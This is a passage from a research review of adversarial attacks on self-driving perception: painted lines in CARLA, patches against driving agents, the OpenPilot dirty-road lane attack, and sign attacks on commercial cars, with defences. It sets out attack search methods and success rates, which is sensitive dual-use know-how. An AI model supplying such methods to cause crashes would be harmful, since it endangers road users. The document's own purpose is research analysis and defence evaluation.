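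The reconstruction was much more accurate than the older method of pasting a flat patch into an image, which wrongly predicted success from steep angles at close range. But beyond 3 m, the reconstruction overestimated the patch's success rate by 15 to 17 percentage points. A car at 50 km/h covers the last 3 m to a sign in about a fifth of a second, so the reconstruction was least accurate at nearly all the distances that matter for driving. Yuan and Zhang treat the physical comparison as a calibration and focus their conclusions on near and medium distances.

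### Editing, relighting and checking

A tester can move, repaint or delete a parked van in a game engine, where it is a separate object. In a basic reconstruction, the van is a patch of splats with no boundary, and deleting it exposes pavement that no camera recorded. *DecoupleGS* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2026) and *Real2Sim* (2026) therefore model moving road users separately from the background, so a tester can give a car a new path.

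Light is harder to change because the splats for a wall recorded at noon include the noon sunlight and shadows. Lou and colleagues recovered material properties such as roughness only for the attacked vehicle, because separating light from material across a whole street has no unique solution and often leaves stray splats. They used an image generator to relight the background, so that part of the scene is no longer a reconstruction. CARLA is less realistic, but it lets a tester lower the sun by an exact amount to check whether a detector fails at sunset.

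Splats also provide no solid surfaces for a car to hit, so *Cam2Sim*'s driving tests use two copies of the street. CARLA detects collisions using its own boxes, and the splats provide the camera images. If a parked car is 30 cm out of place in one copy, the driving model can steer correctly past the visible car and still hit its invisible box in CARLA.

Engineers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reported that a simulation good enough for testing planning may not be good enough for testing perception. The study concludes that new simulation techniques reduce the gap between simulation and reality but do not remove it. A tester can check part of this gap in a reconstruction by recording the street again from another lane and comparing those photographs with the rendered views. The tester can do a similar check without a second drive by using the signs in an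 accurate HD map, but this does not check the lane paint.

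## Painted road patterns: attacks searched for in CARLA

Before researchers searched for attacks in reconstructed streets, they searched in CARLA's own hand-modelled towns. Yuan and Zhang note that such scenes may not match any particular real site. The studies therefore have no real drive to compare with, but they let the attacked software steer a car, which many earlier attack studies had not done.

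### Fooling a frame and changing a drive

An attack can fool a network on many images without changing where the car goes. Suppose a pattern on a stop sign makes a detector miss the sign in 70% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing it in ten frames in a row would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Modular stacks usually include a tracker, which keeps objects in memory between frames, so the car would probably still stop. Real misses tend to cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so the true chance is higher.

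*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested representative attacks that hide objects from detectors in a closed loop, and none caused a collision or a traffic violation. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), such attacks can fail to cause either even with misdetection rates above 70%. Attacks designed to account for the car's motion and the rest of the driving stack did much better.

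*DeepBillboard* (2018) describes a test of adversarial billboards beside a straight campus road, filmed from a car in sun, cloud and dusk. One billboard shifted a steering network's output to the left and another to the right. But the test was open-loop, so even with real footage, nobody knows whether a car under the network's control would have left the lane or recovered.

In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) let the network drive only in simulation. They counted an attack as successful if the car entered the wrong lane or left the road.

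### Painting lines on CARLA's roads

The team used CARLA 0.8.2, which did not let users add new kinds of objects to a scene, so they changed its source code and created a flat, partly transparent canvas in Unreal Engine. They laid copies of it on the road at bends and junctions. The canvas shows an image file that another program can replace, so trying a new pattern does not require rebuilding the town.

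The patterns were black lines, which resemble skid marks and would confuse few human drivers. The attacks targeted two end-to-end models supplied with CARLA, one trained by imitating human drivers in the simulator and the other by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. The team chose stretches of road that the models drove with few or no infractions without the lines.

### Searching without access to the model

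Whether the car crashed is a poor score for a search, because it gives no credit for a near miss. Boloor and colleagues first scored each pattern by adding up the steering angles while the lines were in view. This score fails when the model corrects its steering. If a car steers 10 degrees to one side for ten frames and 10 degrees to the other for the next ten, the sum is zero, even though the car may have left its lane.

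A few months later, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, compared this score with two others. One measures how far the car's path departs from its normal path. The other adds up the absolute change in steering:

score = Σ |steering angle with the pattern − steering angle without it|

The sum runs over the frames in which the pattern is visible. In the example, this score is 200 degrees.

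The search was a black-box attack that needed one simulated drive per pattern, and each drive took 20 to 40 seconds. A coarse grid of two independent lines has 12,960 combinations, which would take three to six days to simulate at that speed, although the paper's estimate is 45 days.

The team therefore used Bayesian optimisation. The program fits a statistical model to the patterns it has already tried. The model predicts a score for each untried pattern, with an uncertainty, and the program next tries the pattern with the largest expected improvement on the best score so far. If the best score is 10, a pattern predicted to score 9 with no uncertainty has an expected improvement of zero, while one with a predicted score of 8 and a standard deviation of 4 has an expected improvement of about 0.8, so the program tries the second. Each search consisted of 400 random runs followed by 600 guided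 ones.

### Results by driving task

The table gives the share of 600 runs in which the imitation model committed any infraction and, in brackets, the share that ended in a collision.

| Score used in the search | Left turn | Straight road | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 81.8% (0%) | 1.0% (0%) | 27.8% (9.5%) |
| Departure from normal path | 35.4% (0%) | 76.2% (2.5%) | 42.8% (24.0%) |
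| Absolute change in steering | 99.8% (0%) | 77.3% (7.5%) | 100% (95.2%) |

Right turns were by far the most dangerous. On left turns the car nearly always crossed into the opposite lane but never hit anything. These percentages describe patterns the search picked, often close variants of one that had already worked, so they don't measure the chance that a random black line causes a crash.

Results on straight roads show that a failed search for attacks doesn't prove that driving is robust. The first paper described driving straight as rather robust, and a search with the original score would have supported that, with infractions in 1% of runs. With a different score, infractions occurred in 77% of runs on the same kind of road.

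To find out why the lines worked, Boloor and colleagues traced the model's strongest internal responses back to the pixels that caused them. On a clean right turn, these pixels followed the double yellow line, and the model steered right (+0.58). With the attack, they lay on the painted lines, and the model steered left (−0.18). The pattern of responses resembled that of an ordinary left turn, where the kerb dominated and the output was −0.24. Based on this one case study, the team suspects that the model treated the lines as a kerb.

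They also tried to make the car go a different way at a junction without committing an infraction. This worked in 25.9% of runs that aimed to change a right turn to driving straight on, 1.4% of runs that aimed to change a right turn to a left turn, and none that aimed to change driving straight on to a left turn.

### Compositing instead of driving

A search with 1,000 simulator runs takes 7 to 25 hours per scenario. Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, replaced most of the runs with image compositing, which pastes a candidate pattern into frames that the simulator has already drawn:

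1. The car drives the clean road three times, once normally, once with random pushes to the left and once with random pushes to the right. The program saves the frames.
2. Calibration runs with coloured markers establish where each point of the canvas appears in each frame, and runs with a plain-coloured canvas establish how the camera renders each colour.
3. For a candidate pattern, the program computes each pixel as (1 − *v*) · *recorded colour* + *v* · *paint colour*. Here *v* is the share of the pixel that the pattern covers, and the paint colour is the one the virtual camera would record.
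4. The driving model computes its steering for these frames. The program calculates how small changes to the pattern would alter the steering, then adjusts the pattern to increase the deviation.
5. CARLA runs the finished pattern in a closed loop.

Calibration takes 61 simulator runs and the search itself takes none. The whole procedure needs at most 2.5 hours per scenario.

The first step includes extra drives because the car can correct its course, so a pattern has to keep working in the views the camera records once the car starts to swerve. With patterns of five rectangles, optimising on the normal drive alone gave an average infraction penalty of 4.17, and adding the two disturbed drives raised it to 6.65. The penalty follows the rules of a CARLA competition, which assign 2 points for a lane violation, 6 for hitting a vehicle or static object, and 9 for hitting a pedestrian.

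Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on 40 scenarios that the imitation model drove without infractions on a clean road. These are the average penalties for five rectangles:

| Conditions | Bayesian search | Compositing |
|---|---|---|
| Clear noon, all scenarios | 4.73 | 6.65 |
| Straight road only | 1.69 | 4.86 |
| Left turns only | 5.60 | 6.65 |
| Right turns only | 7.92 | 9.04 |
| Cloudy noon | 3.56 | 5.87 |
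| Rainy noon | 3.81 | 5.26 |
| Clear sunset | 2.67 | 4.37 |

For a single black rectangle, the gap was small (3.85 against 4.25). Compositing helps most with complex patterns, because five rectangles have 35 adjustable values, too many for a black-box search to handle well. The straight road was still the hardest task, but it was more vulnerable under the stronger search.

The comparison is not quite fair to the older Bayesian search, which is a black-box attack, because compositing is a white-box one. The patterns also lost about a third of their effect at sunset because the team had optimised them for clear noon, even though the simulator, virtual camera and road surface stayed the same.

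Yang and colleagues said they stayed in simulation because nobody can use the method as it stands to cause an accident, and because simulated tests are cheap enough to run in large numbers before a car reaches the road.

### Three newer driving agents

The models in these studies converted an image directly into steering. Later CARLA agents add parts that can override the network's output. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three of these agents, NEAT, TCP and Rails, using the code and settings their developers had submitted to the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition.

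Rails outputs control commands. NEAT and TCP predict waypoints, a series of positions for the car to drive through. A PID controller, a standard formula that reacts to the size, history and rate of change of an error, converts the waypoints into steering and throttle. If the waypoints point too far away from the next target on the route, NEAT and TCP use satellite positioning to steer towards the target instead.

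The team assumed that the attacker knows the image network but not the controller or the rules. They drove each agent through the chosen place several times, used the recordings to optimise a patch for that agent, and inserted that patch into CARLA while the unmodified agent drove. The two goals were to make the car stop and to make it leave its lane. They tested the patches on a straight road and a right turn in one CARLA town.

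| Agent | Stopping attack | Steering attack |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | car stopped | prediction changed, but the car kept its lane until the team switched off the rules |
| NEAT | car stopped | prediction changed, but the car kept its lane even with the rules off |
| Rails | car stopped | not reported |

The stopping attack worked on all three agents, and three repeats with TCP gave the same result. TCP did not stop for a patch of random noise or for one optimised without correcting for how CARLA renders colour and light.

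In the steering attack, the patch made TCP's network output waypoints that pointed left on the straight road, but the car did not turn. To check that the rules were responsible, the team left out the image and fed the agents a constant left turn. Both cars still stayed in their lanes. Wong and colleagues calculate that TCP's rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in that town.

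The rule limits direction but not speed, which probably explains why stopping was easier. The rule may also look more reliable in CARLA than it would be in a city, because the simulated receiver has no setting for satellite signals that reflect off buildings.

"Stopping generalises" means that the same method worked on three agents at one spot on a straight road, with a separate patch for each agent. It does not mean that one patch stops any car. Boloor and colleagues found some line patterns that disturbed both of their models, but *UniAda* (2026) reports that its image changes, and those of two competing methods, transferred only weakly from one CARLA driving model to a related one.

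In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used a vehicle ahead of the target with a screen whose pattern changed in response to the target's movements, which a patch fixed to the road cannot do. In CARLA, the attack diverted both TCP and a newer model, SimLingo, to a destination of the attacker's choice on 34 of 39 routes each. For TCP, success fell from 13 of 13 routes with one junction to 10 of 13 with three. Some of the failures were simulator crashes, so the attack's true success rate in CARLA may be slightly higher. Sun and colleagues also report success with small Donkey Cars in two indoor settings.

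### Testing defences on generated images

CARLA can also supply test images for defences. *CARLA-GEAR* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2024) is a tool that puts a patch on a roadside billboard or the back of a truck, places the camera car and random traffic around it, and saves labelled images. Each test set has several versions that differ only in the patch, which may be absent, random or optimised against a particular network, so any change in a network's score between versions must come from the patch. The tool covers object detection in two and three dimensions, distance estimation, and segmentation.

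The team compared defences in nine billboard scenes and one truck scene. The three that raise an alarm when they detect a patch worked well in most scenes, but all three did badly in the same two billboard scenes and in the truck scene. A developer who had tested only the other seven scenes would have trusted these defences too much.

Two defences cover or smooth out the suspicious part of the image. On one segmentation network, the patches barely lowered the score in six of the ten scenes, and in those scenes the defence did more harm than the attack. The standard score for object detection, mAP, was unreliable because it hardly changed although the patches visibly disrupted the detector's output. Nesti and colleagues call for measures designed for attacks. They did not test attackers who know which defence the car uses, so the alarm rates are probably optimistic.

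These are open-loop tests, so they do not show whether a missed patch would have made the car brake or swerve.

### A link from CARLA to physical cars

*MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that connects CARLA 0.9.15 to real vehicles. Its top layer generates attacks, including 23 that alter the sensor data digitally and 10 that alter objects in the scene. To optimise a pattern, the platform draws the attacked object with a differentiable renderer and the background with CARLA. The middle layer runs the simulation, and the bottom layer passes control commands to hardware. The platform supports two small laboratory robots and commercial cars from Tesla, Xiaomi, Xpeng and Luxeed.

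In the real cars, the platform records each time the driver takes over, along with the driver's brain activity and eye movements. Liu and colleagues propose comparing takeover rates to judge how well a system withstands attacks. But takeovers are an ambiguous measure, because they end the test before anyone can see whether the car would have recovered, and a driver who expects an attack may intervene early.

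The paper is a short demonstration of the platform and reports no measurements from the physical vehicles. It gives no takeover or success rates and doesn't compare the same attack in CARLA and on a car. It is evidence that the connection exists, but not that an attack that works in CARLA also works on a car.

### What a success in CARLA says about a real camera

Most of the attacked networks had been trained in CARLA or adjusted to its images before the attacks. The driving models of Boloor, Yang and Wong and their colleagues learned to drive there. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports retraining the detectors YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 in CARLA before testing attacks, because they performed so poorly on its images. Nesti and colleagues also adjusted three of their networks to CARLA's images. A production car runs a network trained on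 real images, which may have different weaknesses.

The black lines resemble tar seams and skid marks, which are common on real roads. A network trained on real recordings has probably seen thousands of these marks, while one trained on CARLA's much cleaner roads had less reason to learn to ignore them. The attack by Boloor and colleagues may therefore partly reflect a gap in the training set that a developer of real cars has already filled. They recommend more varied training data.

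Colour is a second obstacle. CARLA's daylight bleached Wong and colleagues' patches, so the team switched off lighting effects on them, which kept their colours nearly constant under any simulated sunlight. Printed material on a real road fades, reflects the sky and gets dirty. The uncorrected patch failed against TCP, which suggests that errors in colour and lighting can determine whether an attack works, even with the same network, road and virtual camera. A patch tuned to CARLA's colours could fail in front of a real camera for the same reason.

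The finding about the satellite rule is more likely to carry over. The agents kept their lanes when the team supplied a false steering angle directly, without an image, so the result does not depend on how well CARLA imitates a camera. A developer could repeat that test with the same code on a closed track. Testing the patches would require putting printed copies in front of a real camera. None of the teams that attacked CARLA's road surfaces did this, although other researchers have tried a lane-centering attack on a real car.

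## The dirty road patch: an attack on lane centering checked in simulation and on a real car

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, designed a grey pattern that looks like dirt on a repaired stretch of road and makes a car steer out of its lane. The pattern targets automated lane centering, a driver-assistance function that keeps the car in the middle of its lane while the driver supervises. They attacked OpenPilot, comma.ai's open-source software, which runs on a dashcam-like device and can steer many ordinary cars. Most of their tests used version 0.7.0, from December 2019. Unlike the attacks searched for in CARLA, this one started from real camera recordings, and the team ended with a test on a real car.

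### Why one fooled frame barely moves the car

OpenPilot's network processes 20 camera frames a second. For each frame it estimates the left lane line, the right lane line and a path to follow. The software combines the three into one desired path, giving more weight to the estimates the network is more confident in. A controller then computes the steering angle needed to follow this path.

The car turns toward that angle gradually. OpenPilot sends a steering command every 10 milliseconds, and on the cars in the study each command could change the angle by at most 0.25°. The angle can therefore change by only 1.25° between two camera frames, even if the target is 90°. Sato and colleagues calculate that at 45 mph (72 km/h) this moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame.

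A car in the middle of a 3.6 m highway lane has to move 73.5 cm to touch the line, so the attack must fool many frames in a row. While the steering angle keeps growing at its maximum rate, the sideways distance *y* grows with the cube of time:

*y* = *v*² · *r* · *t*³ / (6 · *L*)

Here *v* is the speed, *r* the rate at which the front wheels' steering angle changes, *t* the time and *L* the distance between the axles. If the front wheels turn 1° for every 15° at the steering wheel and the axles are 2.7 m apart, a car at 45 mph moves sideways about 9 cm in half a second and 73 cm in a full second.

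This rough formula can be compared with three results in an earlier paper by the same team, *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020):

| Speed | Shortest time to the lane line under the steering limit | Time the attack took |
|---|---|---|
| 45 mph | 1.0 s | 1.3 s |
| 65 mph | 0.8 s | 1.0 s |
| 78 mph | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |

The attack took roughly 30% longer than the minimum at all three speeds. It seems to have kept the car near the steering limit for most of that time, so the limit probably determined how long the attack took.

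Each of those frames depends on the ones before it. If the pattern makes the car steer right, the next frame shows the road from slightly further right and at a slightly different angle. A pattern tuned to images from a normal drive therefore has to work on views that the normal drive never produced.

Sato and colleagues compared their method with expectation over transformation, the usual way to handle changing views. The latter optimised the pattern for random positions and angles around a single frame. With the largest patches, their own method succeeded in 100% of scenarios and the random-view method in 50%. With the smallest, the success rates were 66% and 0%.

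### One recorded drive instead of a copy of the road

A simulated copy of the road would supply the missing views, but Sato and colleagues judged this approach too laborious and slow. The attacker would first have to build a detailed 3D scene of the target road, which takes a lot of equipment and engineering work. The simulator would then have to run at every step of the search, which usually takes thousands of steps. If each run took 20 to 40 seconds, as each drive in CARLA did for Boloor and colleagues, 2,000 steps would take 11 to 22 hours for one pattern.

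The team used a single ordinary recording of the road instead, made without any pattern on it. The program works through the recording like this:

1. It converts a frame into a view from above, in which every metre of road covers the same number of pixels. This conversion is called a perspective transformation.
2. It draws the current pattern on the road in that view.
3. It converts the result back to the camera's view and runs OpenPilot's lane detection and steering control on it.
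4. A motion model computes where the car would be at the next frame.
5. The program takes the next recorded frame, seen from above, and shifts and rotates it by the difference between the computed position and the recorded one. It then returns to step 2.

The motion model treats the car as a bicycle with one front and one rear wheel. In its simplest form, the heading changes by (*v* / *L*) · tan(*δ*) · Δ*t* in each step, and the car moves sideways by *v* · sin(heading) · Δ*t*, where *v* is the speed, *L* is the distance between the axles, *δ* is the angle of the front wheel and Δ*t* is the length of the step. The model needs only a few measurements of the car, which manufacturers publish.

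This closed-loop test needs no 3D scene. The asphalt and lane paint come from real photographs, which avoids a game engine's rendering errors. The shifted images lose strips at their edges, but the lane detector uses only a central part of each frame, and that part was still complete after a shift of 1 m and a rotation of 10°.

The shortcut treats the road as flat, which would distort anything standing above the surface, such as a car ahead, but the team used only drives with a clear road in front. The bicycle model also ignores tyre slip. At 78 mph, the formula above implies a sideways acceleration of more than 0.9 g by the time the car reaches the line, about the limit of ordinary tyres on dry asphalt, so a real car might drift more slowly than the simulated one.

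Sato and colleagues added random disturbances to the simulated car to check whether errors in position would spoil the attack. The patterns still worked in 95% of scenarios when the car was on average 1 m from its expected position. Random errors partly cancel out, but tyre slip would always reduce the drift.

Simulated copies of real roads take less work to build now than they did then. Cam2Sim builds a street from one car's front camera, and attackers can now search for attack patterns inside neural reconstructions. For a drift of less than a metre on an empty, flat road, shifting recorded frames probably still takes less work.

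### How the search works

The search is a white-box attack, but the program cannot trace a change in the pattern all the way to the steering angle, because the steering controller is not differentiable. Sato and colleagues instead used the slope of the desired path, which the controller follows, so a path that bends left steers the car left. The program sums the slopes over all frames and all points along the path, and it penalises patterns that stand out too much from the road.

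The pattern must work in every frame, so the program computes a change for each frame and combines them, giving more weight to frames in which the pattern covers more pixels. The team limited the pattern to shades of grey darker than the lane paint and kept the real lane lines visible so that a human driver would still recognise the lane.

An attentive driver could take over, so the team counted an attack as successful only if the car reached the lane line within 2.5 seconds, a common estimate of a driver's reaction time. In an online survey of 100 people, fewer than 20% said they would take over when shown the most conspicuous pattern as it would look 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane. For the two less conspicuous versions, the share was about the same as for a clean patch. The participants judged still images, and the team accepted only people who said they would leave the system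 on when the road had no patch.

### Recorded drives, a simulator and a paper road

The team collected evidence in four stages, and each stage replaced different parts of a real attack.

| Stage | Camera images | Pattern | Car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | real, shifted by the program | added digitally | bicycle model | 97.5–100% of 80 scenarios |
| LGSVL simulator | rendered | rendered | simulated physics | success from all 18 starting positions |
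| Miniature road | real | printed on paper | none, camera on a tripod | steering decision within 5% of the design |
| Toyota Camry | real, but unused for lane detection | none | real | hit boxes in 10 of 10 trials |

In no stage did a real car drive over a printed pattern.

The 80 scenarios came from 40 ten-second clips of real driving in California, half on highways and half on local roads. The team attacked each clip once to the left and once to the right. An attack succeeded if the car touched the lane line, and on local roads a drift of 28.5 cm was enough. The least conspicuous patterns succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios and took 0.903 seconds on average. The other two versions succeeded every time, in about 0.89 seconds. The team used the same program to design the patterns and to test them, so these rates show that the search worked but are weak evidence about a real road.

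The LGSVL test was more independent because a physics engine computed the car's motion, including the tyres. The team connected OpenPilot 0.6.6 to the simulator and built two scenes, a highway with a concrete barrier on the left and a local road with an oncoming truck. The car hit the barrier or the truck from every starting position, after 0.97 seconds on the highway and 1.36 seconds on the local road. Without the pattern, its average deviation was at most 2 cm. The highway time, at 65 mph, is close to the 1.0 seconds the earlier paper gives for a recorded drive at that speed, which suggests that tyre slip did not matter much there.

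The cars probably reached the pattern on similar paths from all 18 starting positions, because OpenPilot steered them back towards the middle of the lane before the pattern took effect. The pattern was about twice as long as in the recorded drives. The simulator could not keep up with OpenPilot's control loop, so the team ran the software step by step, which removes the computing delays of a real car. The paper doesn't describe either scene as a copy of a real road.

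For the miniature test, the team printed a road and a pattern on paper at a scale of 1:12 and filmed them with OpenPilot's own camera device. The program had predicted a steering angle of 23.4° to the left, and OpenPilot output 24.5°. Without the pattern, it output 0.9° to the right. With the pattern, the angle stayed between 20° and 25° in 12 lighting conditions.

This is the only stage with a printed pattern and a real camera. The camera stood still for these measurements, so there was no motion blur. The team also recorded videos while moving the device around the paper road, and the detected lane still bent to the left. The steering decision did not affect the next image in either case. The brightest light, 1,210 lux, corresponds to an overcast day, and bright sunlight is about 90 times stronger. The network also carries information from one frame to the next, and on a tripod it receives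 the same view repeatedly, which would not happen in a moving car.

### What went into the Camry

For the last stage, the team installed OpenPilot on a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove it at 28 mph (45 km/h) on a little-used dead-end road. They placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane to stand in for a barrier or an oncoming vehicle. The car hit the boxes in all ten trials with the attack, five times with its front and five times with its side. It never touched them in ten trials without the attack. If the trials were independent, the true collision rate with the attack in this set-up is at least 74%, at 95% confidence.

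The team changed OpenPilot's code to replace the lane network's live output with a sequence of false lane positions recorded in the LGSVL simulation at the same speed. The Camry's camera filmed an ordinary road with a double yellow line and no attack pattern, and the network's output for that road did not affect the steering during the attack.

The test therefore covers everything after lane detection. It shows that a real controller and real steering turn these false lane positions into a collision within a short distance. It does not show whether a printed pattern on that road would have produced the same false positions. If the real car had drifted more slowly than the simulated one, its camera would have had a different view of a real pattern, which might have lost its effect, while the recorded sequence continued regardless. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving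 Car Platforms* summarises the study as showing that road patches cause lane departures within the driver's reaction time. That is accurate for the simulations, but the real-car test provides no evidence about the patch.

The Camry's lane departure warning did not sound because it uses the same lane detection that the attack had replaced. The forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency brake never engaged. Sato and colleagues suspect that Toyota sets the brake to act only when a collision is almost certain. The cardboard may also have contributed, since it reflects radar much more weakly than a metal car.

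The team says it did not test a pattern on the road because it had no access to a private track and OpenPilot would not engage on the Camry below 28 mph. *Tricking Lane Detection*, from the Chinese company Tencent, reports that markings placed on a road misled Tesla's Autopilot while it was steering a car. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021) describes these markings as small stickers on a road without lane lines. When Sato and colleagues drew false lines on recorded roads that already had lane lines, the attack on OpenPilot worked in at most 54% of scenarios, and in only 2.5% when the false lines were short.

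### Newer lane models

The 2019 version of OpenPilot is out of date. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) describes a later network called Supercombo, which processes the image with a different architecture and also takes in traffic conventions and the desired state of the car. An attack made for one version may fail on another. Sato and colleagues tested three OpenPilot versions from 2019 and earlier, and a pattern made for one worked on another only 63% of the time on average.

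Sato and Chen applied the same method to four lane detectors from academic research, using 20 recorded highway drives. They connected each detector to OpenPilot's steering control.

| Detector | Accuracy on a standard test, no attack | Left the human driver's path without an attack | Patch succeeded | Drawn line succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% | 20% | 98% | 95% |
| SCNN | 89% | 30% | 98% | 70% |
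| UltraFast | 87% | 25% | 90% | 93% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 5% | 78% | 48% |

PolyLaneNet, the detector with the lowest accuracy, drove best and resisted both attacks best. The standard accuracy score counts any point on a detected lane line as wrong if it is more than 20 pixels off, even if the line runs parallel to the real one and would guide the car correctly. PolyLaneNet also favours straight lines, which helps on highways but might not on bends. Three of the detectors drove badly even without an attack, so their high attack success rates partly reflect a weak match between detector and controller. A follow-up, *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022), proposes scores based on how far a detector's errors would move the car.

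Recent studies attack models that plan a whole route from camera images. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on such planners with recorded drives. On one drive, the collision rate of a planner called DiffusionDrive rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, but no planner left the road or entered a lane in the wrong direction. Those rates equal one in six and one in three, so the drive may contain very few test scenes. The newer planners failed by running into something ahead, unlike the lane-centering software of 2019. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (July 2026) still used OpenPilot as its example of a conventional lane-following system in closed-loop tests in CARLA.

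The physical tests in 2026 used small vehicles. Sun and colleagues displayed their changing pattern on a phone screen in front of one. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) put a camouflage that hides cars from detectors on a 1:18 model car. The camouflage worked in 66% to 73% of cases, about 10% less often than in CARLA, and the study attributes the drop mainly to CARLA scenes that did not match the real setting. None of these 2025 and 2026 results comes from a full-sized car driving over a printed pattern.

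### Commercial cars and traffic signs

The best evidence on physical attacks against cars that people can buy concerns signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024 and drove them past stop signs and speed limit signs bearing printed patterns designed to hide the signs from detectors. They reproduced three published attacks, each against two open detectors, and tried all six versions on every sign type that each car recognised, making 30 combinations with three runs each.

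Two combinations worked in all three runs, both against the same car's stop sign recognition. The other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks on models the attacker could not inspect.

One reason is that some cars keep signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to each of four parked cars for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still displayed the sign at the right place. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. An attack that worked 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments would hide the sign on only 35% of approaches. A false sign needs to be detected only once, so one that the car had a 10% chance of detecting at each of those moments would appear on 65% of approaches.

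The result doesn't carry over directly to lane centering, because a car can keep a detected sign in memory until it passes it but has to keep measuring its position in the lane. The study also tested at 5 mph in a sunny rooftop car park, using attacks designed without access to the cars' software, whereas the dirty road patch relied on full access. Still, it shows that high success rates on research models can fall to almost zero on commercial cars, and the 63% transfer between OpenPilot versions was measured only in simulation.

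### What defences achieved

The steering limit already slows the attack, but tightening it would help little. Because the drift grows with the cube of time, halving the permitted steering rate would give the driver only 26% more time. Extending that time from 0.9 to 2.5 seconds would require a limit about 21 times lower, which is probably too low for the car to follow ordinary bends.

Sato and colleagues tried five ways of cleaning the camera image before the network processes it: JPEG compression, fewer brightness levels, added noise, blurring, and a second network that redraws the image. At strong settings, each lowered the attack's success, but OpenPilot also left its lane when there was no attack. At settings that left normal driving intact, the attack still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. These filters target faint changes to single pixels, and the dirt pattern consists of larger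 shapes that survive them.

Comparing the detected lane with an HD map could expose the attack, but the team did not test this. Driver-assistance systems generally lacked such maps at the time, and an error in the car's estimated position could trigger false alarms.

In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) changed how OpenPilot handles uncertain results. They had noticed that the network's confidence in the lane lines drops sharply near the pattern. In the original software, this drop made the attack worse, because the software then relied less on the lane lines and more on the predicted path, which the pattern had bent.

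When confidence is low, their version reuses the most confident result from the last 0.35 seconds, estimates the uncertainty of each point on the lane lines, steers within cautious limits based on those estimates, and brakes. In LGSVL, the largest drift fell from 0.8–1.2 m to 0.1–0.4 m, a reduction of 55% to 91%, and the car stayed in its lane. On a recorded highway drive, the reduction was 67%.

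Jiao and colleagues used patterns designed against the original software. An attacker who knows about the defence could search for a pattern that bends the path while keeping the confidence high. The paper also doesn't report how often the defence raises false alarms on ordinary worn or dirty roads, and needless hard braking on a highway is dangerous.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, measured how often drivers and standard safety features prevent accidents with the newer OpenPilot 0.9.7. In the MetaDrive simulator, they shifted the curvature that the network requested by 3% while the car drove over the supposed patch, rather than rendering a pattern on the road. They took the 3% figure from earlier work. They therefore assumed that an attack on the newer network would succeed and tested only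 what happens next. Without protection, all 120 lane attacks ended in an accident.

| Protection | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| Emergency brake with its own sensor | 41% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 s | 48% |
| Both, plus limits on unsafe commands | 53% |
| Driver who reacts after 1 s | 78% |

A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react could not have stopped an attack that takes 0.9 seconds. Either the simulated attacks often worked more slowly, or the driver was already reacting to something else, such as the slower car ahead that was part of every scenario. That car is also why the emergency brake helped in the simulation but not in the Camry, where the road ahead was empty apart from the boxes. On a simulated icy road, the driver, the command limits and a brake that relied on the attacked data together prevented only 18% of lane accidents, compared with 47% on a dry road.

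The protections also interfered with each other. When the attack falsified both the lane and the distance to the car ahead, a driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. Adding the command limits and the emergency brake lowered this to 50–52%. Chen and colleagues had given the brake priority over the driver, so it overrode the driver's attempts to steer back into the lane.

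## GoMentum Station: simulated pedestrian tests repeated on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes pedestrian tests run in a simulated replica of GoMentum Station, a Californian test site. Some of the tests were then repeated at the site with a full-sized car that drove itself using its own sensors and software. In the dirty road patch study, by contrast, the real Camry steered by recorded lane positions instead of its own camera. The team behind the pedestrian tests came from the University of California, LG (the maker of LGSVL) and a regional branch of the American motoring association AAA.

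### From laser scans to a textured mesh

GoMentum Station, in Concord, California, has 19 miles of road and 48 intersections for testing automated cars. To copy one of its urban areas, the team drove around it and collected hundreds of gigabytes of lidar scans, photographs and position data. Software turned the lidar points into a mesh, a continuous surface of small flat polygons that covers the road, kerbs, buildings and signs. The team converted tens of thousands of photographs into textures, the images that a game engine lays over a surface, and applied them to the mesh. They used LGSVL to mark the lane lines, driving directions, speeds, crosswalks and traffic signs.

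The real car and the simulated one used the same HD maps, so a mistake in a map would affect both versions of a test and could not explain a difference between them.

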